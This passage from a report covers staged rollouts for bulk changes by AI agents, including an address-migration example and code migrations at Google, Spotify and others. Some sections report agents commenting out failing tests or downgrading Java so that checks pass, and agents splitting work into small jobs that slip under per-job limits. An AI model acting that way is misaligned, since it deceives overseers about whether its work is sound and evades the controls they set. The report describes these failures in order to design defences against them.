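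The idempotency key combines the job, the script's checksum and the item. Without the checksum, a service that stores keys could return the faulty script's result for the corrected script's request. But the corrected script's new key would also let the service repeat a payment or email, so the harness must never rerun an item if it can't undo the first attempt.

Bilal and colleagues propose a similar procedure for network and cloud operations but have not tested it. They say a working version would also have to handle simultaneous agents, retries and partly failed actions, which is why the procedure here uses a lease, keys and item statuses.

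### The 10,000 addresses

Suppose the agent's script handles every address format correctly, and the dry run shows no errors. But the customer database silently cuts off street addresses longer than 40 characters, and ten of the 10,000 customers have addresses that long. The dry run can't reveal this because it writes nothing to the database.

On Monday the harness converts the first 20 records. The checker compares the saved fields with the old lines and finds no difference, either right away or a day later. An employee reads the 20 pairs and releases the second stage. The harness converts 200 more records on Tuesday and waits a week, because this is the first stage large enough to reveal slow errors. Both checks pass again. There was an 80 percent chance (0.978¹⁰) that none of the ten long streets were in the first 220 records.

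The following Tuesday, the harness converts 2,000 records, and the checker finds two street values that are shorter than in the old lines. The harness blocks promotion. When the agent asks to convert the next record, the harness refuses. The server restarts during the night. The new session loads the saved stage status, which shows that stage 3 failed its check, and stays paused.

On Wednesday the employee chooses to undo the changes to the two bad records and keep the other 2,218. The harness confirms that nobody has edited the two records since, then restores them. The agent changes the script to put long streets on two lines. This gives the script a new checksum, so the old releases no longer apply. After the employee approves the new version, the harness starts again with 20 untouched records, then 200, then 2,000. The last stage contains 5,562 records, including the two restored ones.

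The company had two damaged addresses for a day, whereas a single run would have damaged ten. The tradeoff was a second wait of nine days.

### Designs from 2026

GitHub's *Safe Rollout* describes how to introduce automated workflows in steps. A workflow starts in report-only mode and moves to "staged" mode, in which it previews its changes. Despite its name, staged mode changes nothing, so it corresponds to a dry run. The workflow may then go through shadow evaluation, in which it makes real changes to a safe target outside production, such as a temporary repository, before it writes to the live system. GitHub recommends staged mode when the main doubt is whether the workflow makes good decisions, and shadow evaluation when the writes themselves need testing, for instance to check whether simultaneous runs create duplicates. A workflow that has completed these steps can still change 10,000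 live records at once, so it also needs a staged executor.

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes four states for changes that an agent makes to its own prompts, memory or tools:

1. Candidate: the agent has proposed a change, and nobody may alter it any further.
2. Audit-passed: on fresh test cases, the change improves at least one main goal by a set margin, keeps any loss in protected abilities within set limits, and passes mandatory checks such as limits on permissions.
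3. Canary: the changed agent handles a limited part of the work.
4. Committed: the change has met criteria fixed in advance and becomes permanent. If it fails them, the old configuration returns.

Lonkar tested the audit's statistics by simulating 3,000 campaigns of ten proposed changes each. Harmful changes lowered the true score by 0.10, and the audit required an improvement of at least 0.05. When the evaluator overrated changes by 0.25, harmful ones looked like improvements of 0.15. An audit that used the evaluator's scores without measuring their error accepted at least one harmful change in 2,997 campaigns, while an audit that measured the error first accepted none. But with 5,000 cases per measurement, the stricter audit also rejected about a third of the good changes, and it needed at least 20,000 to accept them all. The billing company doesn't have that many records, but it can adopt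 two of Lonkar's rules: someone must have explicit authority to stop a canary, and whatever is being tested must not change while the canary runs.

Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems that use language models to run online services. Fourteen only gave advice, six investigated problems without changing anything, and two could make changes. Of these two, Nissist had a user study with 20 engineers and five incidents, and STRATUS had run only on interactive benchmarks. Neither had a controlled comparison in live operation. Zhao and colleagues propose that an agent earn authority in steps, starting with saved data, then moving to a sandbox, a "shadow mode" and finally a small canary. Their shadow mode, unlike GitHub's, writes nothing. They would also withdraw authority if, for example, unsupported actions became more common.

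| Design | What moves through the stages | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's ladder | A workflow's permission to write | Guidance without test results |
| Lonkar's four states | A new version of an agent's configuration | Simulation of the statistics only |
| Zhao and colleagues' adoption path | An agent's authority | Proposal based on an audit of other systems |
| Bilal and colleagues' levels of autonomy | An agent's authority and, at the upper levels, each change it makes | Proposal |

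Only the last of these designs stages individual changes, and none of the four has evidence from a real bulk operation.

### Slower work and careless approvals

Nine more days is a long wait for eight addresses, so the number of stages should depend on how much an error costs and whether anyone can reverse it. As calculated earlier, doubling the converted total at each stage instead of increasing it tenfold adds six days and prevents about 2.5 bad records if the script is faulty. If one script in five is faulty, that is an average of half a record per job. The extra stages therefore save an average of €5 per job if a bad address costs €10 to repair, and €2,000 if a payment to the wrong account costs €4,000.

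| Job | Reasonable stages |
|---|---|
| 30 spelling corrections, originals saved | Dry run, then all 30 |
| 10,000 addresses, originals saved | 20, 200, 2,000, the rest |
| 10,000 refunds | The company's own account, then 10 customers, then double the total each time |

Bilal and colleagues suggest a risk score for such decisions, a weighted sum of how much a change affects, how unfamiliar it is and how little of it the tests cover. The company has to choose the weights. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) describes a system that first tries each repair in a simulated copy. The system applies the repair automatically if its confidence that the repair can be rolled back is high enough, and otherwise asks a person. The billing company could similarly let a program promote the address stages when every check passes, but require an employee to release refunds.

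Employees may also learn to approve each stage without looking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 of them, users had approved everything automatically to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session, some by turning on a mode that skips the prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), the only alternative that commercial agents offer is often an automatic reviewer that users have little control over.

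Staging reduces the number of prompts. The 10,000 addresses need one approval of the plan and three releases, or fewer releases if a program promotes some stages. Each release can then show the reviewer more than a command. Bilal and colleagues propose a fixed set of documents that includes the change, the completed checks and the conditions for a rollback. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing what the user could still recover. The company can also test its reviewers by occasionally adding a made-up bad record to the 20 pairs on the screen. If a reviewer approves the stage without noticing it, the harness withholds the release and sends the stage to another reviewer.

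A long series of approvals does not justify skipping the next one. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that people may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or pressure to finish, without trusting the agent any more than before.

### One job split into many

A limit on each job fails if someone splits the work into smaller jobs. Suppose the harness lets any job change 20 records without a release. An agent that submits 500 jobs of 20 can then convert all 10,000 addresses without asking anyone. The agent may not intend to evade the rule, because small batches in fresh contexts are a good way to keep its error rate low. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) gives a similar example in which three $90 purchases each stay below a $100 limit per purchase but together exceed a daily limit of $250.

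*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulated the problem with 50 purchasing agents. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, and their company was willing to risk $250,000 in total. When a price alert led them all to buy at once, every order passed its own check, but the company exceeded its limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With a thousand agents, the factor was 48. A shared budget that counted each order before it went out kept every run within the limit.

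Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also simulated agents that split a $1.5 million transfer into small orders. The separate checks let all of it through. The shared budget admitted $459,000, no matter how small the orders were. It counted each dollar as 52 cents of risk, a cautious estimate of what the company would lose after cancellations and refunds, so the admitted orders used about $239,000 of the $250,000 limit. An automatic stop that reacted to losses after they occurred ended slightly over the limit if it measured losses instantly, and at 2.2 times the limit if the figures arrived late.

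The budget also has drawbacks. It let through only 14 percent of the purchases during the rush, and then blocked ordinary ones until it was refilled. When it counted only half the true risk, the company exceeded its limit in 32 percent of runs. Refilling it also gives agents that wait another chance to place orders. With three budget periods, a campaign that spread out its orders got 72 percent of them through.

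For the billing company, a shared budget means counting changed records across jobs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) attaches the budget to the owner's credentials, so an agent gains nothing by passing work to sub-agents. It also raises the price of each new request according to how many came before, using the factor

1 + λ × Σ 2^(−age/T)

where the sum covers all earlier requests, λ sets how strongly they count, and T is the time after which their effect halves. With λ at 0.5 and T at one day, four requests made a moment ago triple the price of the fifth. If the agent waits a day, the price only doubles. An agent that submits 500 small jobs in a row would soon use up its budget, while one that makes an occasional small change would hardly notice the difference.

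The company still has to decide which changes to count together. If it counts by job description, "fix German addresses" and "fix British addresses" count as two jobs. If it counts every change to the address fields, agents that update addresses at customers' request will reach the limit of 20 by mid-morning. It could exempt changes that a customer has asked for individually and count all the others together. The database is the best place to keep that count, because another department's agent may use different credentials and a different harness but still has to write to the same records.

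## Mass code changes across many repositories

Software companies have published results from real bulk operations that made the same change in thousands of places in their own code. Most of these companies keep their code in many repositories, each holding a program or library and its history. To change a repository, someone sends its owners a pull request, a proposed edit that they can test, read and then merge or decline.

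Code suits staging better than customer records do. Most repositories have automated tests, so a program can test a change before anyone merges it. Spotify built a tool that makes a change in temporary copies of hundreds of repositories, runs their tests and lists the failures without sending a pull request. Version history also makes it easy to restore the old code, at least until a released version has written data. Each repository also has owners who know it well, whereas nobody at the billing company knows 10,000 addresses.

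### Splitting a change into pieces

Google made such changes with scripts long before it used language models for them. It keeps most of its code in a single repository, so it splits a large change by project and owner. Wright, in *Large-Scale Changes*, describes the process:

1. The engineer explains the change in a short document, and a group of about a dozen experienced colleagues discusses it.
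2. A script generates the edits.
3. Rosie, Google's tool for managing such changes, splits them into pieces that can each go in alone.
4. For each piece, Rosie runs every test that depends on the edited files, sends the piece to a reviewer and submits it after approval.
5. Another tool flags new code that uses the old method, so that the problem doesn't return.

Splitting a large change into pieces makes failed tests easier to trace, which is easy with 25 files but very hard with 10,000. The pieces must work in any order, since one owner may approve today and another in three weeks. When Google's engineers rename a function, they often keep the old name as an alias for the new one, so that code using either name works.

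A change split into pieces is staged only if each piece waits for earlier ones to succeed. Rosie limits how many pieces are open at once, but each piece goes through whether or not the earlier ones worked. Spotify added staging to Fleetshift, its tool for changing many repositories, which can now divide them into cohorts and change the next cohort only after enough of the previous one has run successfully. The order starts with the least critical repositories and also depends on how good their tests and monitoring are.

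Spotify introduced cohorts partly because some of its data programs run only once a day, and a bad change may corrupt their output without making them fail. But Fleetshift counts a run as successful if the program doesn't fail, so the cohorts mainly catch crashes that the tests missed, and corrupted data could still pass.

In 2022 Fleetshift used scripts to create more than 270,000 pull requests. Software merged 77 percent of them after their tests passed, and people merged another 11 percent.

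### From scripts to agents

Scripts handle unusual code poorly. Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025) reports that the company's script for updating Java libraries grew to more than 20,000 lines. Spotify therefore let an agent write the edits and kept the rest of the process. By November 2025, teams had merged more than 1,500 of the agent's pull requests. InfoQ's *Rewriting All of Spotify's Code Base, All the Time* (2026) reports that 1,000 of the agent's pull requests are now merged every ten days, up from 1,000 every three months half a year earlier. These figures exclude pull requests that owners declined, so they don't show an acceptance rate.

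Google has published more detail in three papers. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes how three developers widened 39 kinds of identifier from 32 to 64 bits before the 32-bit values ran out. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) covers several migrations, including updating old test files from JUnit 3 to JUnit 4. *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (Christopher, Crossan and colleagues, 2025) analyses a mostly scripted project to make Google's software run on Arm processors.

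Airbnb and Asana used models to replace Enzyme, an outdated testing library. *AI-Accelerated Migrations* (Covey-Brandt, 2025) describes Airbnb's method, and *We need to talk about migrations with AI* (Gergely) reports on Asana's. *Confidently Automating Changes Across a Diverse Fleet* (Bleifer) describes a trial at Netflix that added one harmless log message to each service.

| Change | Source | Size | What people did | What came first |
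|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, wider identifiers | Ziftci and colleagues | 595 code changes | Left 36% as the model wrote them, edited 38%, wrote 26% themselves | Identifiers used in few places |
| Google, JUnit | Nikolov and colleagues | 5,359 files | Committed about 87% of the model's code unchanged | Not reported |
| Google, Arm | Christopher and colleagues | 38,156 code changes | Refused 5% of early packages, then 0.6% | The largest services |
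| Airbnb, Enzyme | Covey-Brandt | About 3,400 files | Finished fewer than 100 files by hand | All files, then samples of the failures |
| Asana, Enzyme | Gergely | Over 4,000 files | Not reported | The easiest and most often edited files |
| Netflix, log message | Bleifer | 120 services, later over 2,000 | Stepped in for 44%, later 21% | Java services |

Nikolov and colleagues found that the model wrote 80 percent of the code in their identifier changes, but in most cases an engineer had to revert at least some of its edits. A large share of the code can therefore need no correction even when most changes contain an error.

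### What the first repositories taught

Ziftci and colleagues report that Google's developers began with small identifiers to learn the system, doing more of the work by hand at first. By the time they reached the identifier that needed the most edits, the model was making 72 percent of them. Developers could not learn from the small identifiers how a change affects many teams at once. For the two largest, the owners released the new code slowly and watched for side effects without help from the system.

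The Arm project began with Google's largest services, although the usual advice is to start where mistakes matter least. A small team worked through each service with its owners and tested it carefully. Sometimes almost nothing in a package would build until simple fixes to a few shared libraries cleared many errors at once. Those fixes also helped smaller services that used the same libraries. Google then automated the process. A monitoring program gradually moved each service to Arm machines and withdrew it from them if it crashed or failed more often than before. Google withdrew 1.8 percent of applications in early tests, 1 percent after fixing some bugs, and under 0.8 percent in the final phase. Refusals by owners fell to zero in that phase, but only because Google approved the changes centrally.

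Netflix's change, a log message, could hardly break anything, so nearly every delay came from the process or the service. The first 120 services took 86 days. Some notifications reached nobody because the services had no contact details, pull requests sat open for weeks, and many releases waited for manual approval. After fixing much of this, Netflix changed more than 2,000 services in 26 days. A harmless change is a good first test of the process, but it provides no evidence about whether the next, riskier change is safe.

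In 2024, Asana used early models to convert about a quarter of its files, choosing those that were easy to convert or often edited. This made sense because the easy files took little work and the often-edited ones brought the most benefit. But the remaining files were harder, so the early success rate would have been too optimistic for them. Asana converted the rest in two weeks in 2026 with OpenAI's Codex.

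The second part of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) explains that a prompt written for one repository can require a change that is impossible in another, for example because the other uses an older version of the language. The prompt should therefore state when to do nothing. A first stage drawn only from modern repositories would not expose this problem, so it should include repositories that use each language version.

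A fourth part covers a later job, in which the agent had to move about 1,800 data programs to new datasets. Spotify first gave it a guide written for people, and it often guessed wrongly which old field matched which new one. Tables listing every match prevented most of these errors. Where the right match depended on how a field was used, Spotify told the agent to leave the field unchanged and add a comment for the owner. One of the three types of program varied too much between teams, so Spotify left it out. The job produced 240 pull requests.

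### Where tests and reviewers fail

Spotify considers the most serious failure to be a change that passes the tests but does the wrong thing, because reviewers rarely spot it among thousands of changes. Some repositories have few tests, and in the dataset job most had none that ran automatically, so the owners had to test each change by hand. Agents can also weaken the tests they have to pass. According to InfoQ, Spotify's agents commented out failing tests or switched to an older version of Java.

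Spotify responded by having a second model judge the finished edit against the original prompt. The judge vetoed about a quarter of the agent's sessions, and the agent corrected its work in half of those. Spotify had not measured how often the vetoes were right, and it later removed the judge because it blocked valid changes and the agents had improved. A fixed rule is a simpler safeguard against deleted tests. The harness can run the original tests on the new code and send any test edits to a person for review.

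That rule doesn't work for Airbnb and Asana, where the tests themselves had to change. A rewritten test may pass because it no longer checks anything. The company can check for this by planting a bug in the program and confirming that the new test fails.

If the agent changes a library that 200 other repositories use, a stage that changes only the library's repository can break all 200. When Google replaced an old date library, its engineers mapped which files depended on each other and changed each group of interdependent files together. Where a group connected to code they weren't ready to change, they added functions that convert between the old and new types. Fifty repositories that rely on one library also provide less evidence than 50 unrelated ones (see the section on sample size).

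Test machines can become a bottleneck too. If tests take 20 minutes per repository and the company has 40 machines, a stage of 50 repositories takes 40 minutes and a stage of 645 takes almost six hours. If the agent needs three attempts at each repository, the larger stage takes more than 16 hours, and other employees' tests have to wait. Rosie therefore runs its tests at low priority.

Large test runs also produce false alarms. If each of 1,000 tests has a 0.1 percent chance of failing at random, at least one will fail in 63 percent of runs, even if the change is correct. When Google submits these changes, it ignores tests that have recently been unreliable. Wright considers this safe because the edits come from scripts and are supposed to leave the program's behaviour unchanged. An agent's edits are less predictable, so a company using agents should rerun such tests instead of ignoring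 them.

Reviewers are the scarcest resource, so Google limited the number of changes per week in the JUnit update to avoid overwhelming them. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports that the company has had 76 percent more pull requests to review since its engineers adopted AI tools. Wright found that code owners often give mass changes only a cursory look because they trust the engineers behind them. Google now sends most such changes to a single expert, who uses software to approve every edit that matches the expected pattern and reads only the exceptions.

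This works well for scripts, which make nearly identical edits. An agent may solve the same problem in 50 different ways, most of which would count as exceptions. Spotify is considering letting the person who runs a migration approve its pull requests. That would save time, but this person probably wrote the prompt and may not notice its mistakes. For an agent's changes, it is safer to have an independent expert review every change in the first two stages and a random sample in the later ones. The owners then need to review only the changes that require their knowledge of the program.

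### Correcting the prompt after stage two

Suppose a company wants an agent to replace an old date library in 1,000 repositories. The harness shuffles the list and plans stages of 5, 50, 300 and 645. The first stage goes well. In the second, reviewers find three repositories where the agent mishandled time intervals. The old library's intervals exclude their final instant, but the agent's replacements include it, so a payment at exactly midnight counts towards two days. An engineer adds a sentence about this to the prompt.

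The company now has 52 changes that look correct, but the old prompt produced all of them, so they don't show whether the new prompt is ready for the stage of 300. The added sentence could cause new errors. For example, the agent may now exclude the end of every date range, even for holiday bookings in which the last day counts.

If the new error affects 4 percent of repositories, a stage of 300 would contain 12 bad changes on average. The company should instead start again with 5 untouched repositories, then 50, then 300, which leaves 590 for the last stage. The first 55 have an 89 percent chance of including at least one bad change (1 − 0.96⁵⁵), and the average number of bad changes before the halt drops from 12 to about 3. If all 55 are correct, the error rate could still be about 5 percent by the rule of three, or nearly 50 of the other 890 repositories.

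The company also has to decide what to do with the 55 repositories from the first two stages. It searches them for time intervals and finds two more errors that both the tests and the reviewers missed:

| Repositories changed with the old prompt | Number | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong intervals found in review | 3 | Restore the old code and redo |
| Wrong intervals found in the search | 2 | Restore the old code and redo |
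| Correct intervals | 4 | Keep |
| No intervals | 46 | Keep |

Redoing the 50 good repositories with the new prompt could introduce errors into working code, and reviewers would have to check it again. A repository needs redoing only if its result no longer meets the requirements. If the engineer had changed the goal, for instance by choosing a different new library, all 55 would need redoing. The engineer should restore the old code in the five bad repositories immediately, but redo them only after the new prompt has passed its stage of 50. The results from those five shouldn't count as evidence for the new prompt, because the engineer wrote it with their errors in mind.

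The 50 good repositories are still useful for a trial. The agent can run the new prompt on temporary copies of their original code, and a program can compare the results with the accepted changes. This would probably expose the holiday error without involving any owner. But the trial can't replace the new first stages, because the old prompt succeeded on all 50 repositories, so they may be easier than average.

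During a test migration, Airbnb deliberately kept the files it had already converted successfully while it changed its prompt. Covey-Brandt's *Accelerating Large-Scale Test Migration with LLMs* reports that the first run converted 75 percent of the files in four hours. The engineers then sampled the failures, improved the prompt until the sample passed, ran it on all the remaining files, kept those that passed and repeated the process. InfoQ (2025) reports that 97 percent of the files were done after four days. Covey-Brandt notes that the final prompt ends up fitted to the hardest files.

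This method is sound if an automatic check reliably judges every file, because it then doesn't matter which prompt produced each one. If the check misses errors and the company relies on people reading a sample, that sample is evidence only about files produced by the same prompt.

### Pull requests to other people's projects

An agent can also send pull requests to open-source projects whose maintainers never asked for them. Many maintainers are volunteers. The agent may write each pull request in minutes, but if each takes 15 minutes to review, 1,000 of them take 250 hours. Staging limits the total, but the sender still uses maintainers' time to learn from the first stage. A first stage of five would take them over an hour to review, even if every change is correct.

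Wright describes the same imbalance inside Google, where better tools let one engineer burden many reviewers. Google's approval group can reject a cleanup that isn't worth reviewers' time. Open-source maintainers have no such group to protect them from bulk changes sent by outsiders.

The sender should do as much as possible before contacting anyone. The agent can read each project's rules on contributions, drop the projects that don't want AI-written code, and run the tests in its own copy. A person can then ask a few maintainers whether they want the change, which takes them a minute instead of 15. The agent should send code only to those who agree. The sender should treat silence from strangers as a refusal, whereas inside a company, Rosie adds another reviewer when an owner doesn't respond.

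The harness should limit pull requests per maintainer as well as per project. If one person maintains 30 of the 1,000 projects, a random first stage may include only one of them, but the last stage could send that person more than 15 requests at once. If that maintainer refuses, the harness should remove all 30 projects from the list.

Even careful senders can together overwhelm a project. If 200 companies each choose five well-known projects from the same 100 for their first stage and send one pull request to each, every project receives ten on average. No company can prevent this by limiting its own pull requests, so projects need to limit what they accept from newcomers.
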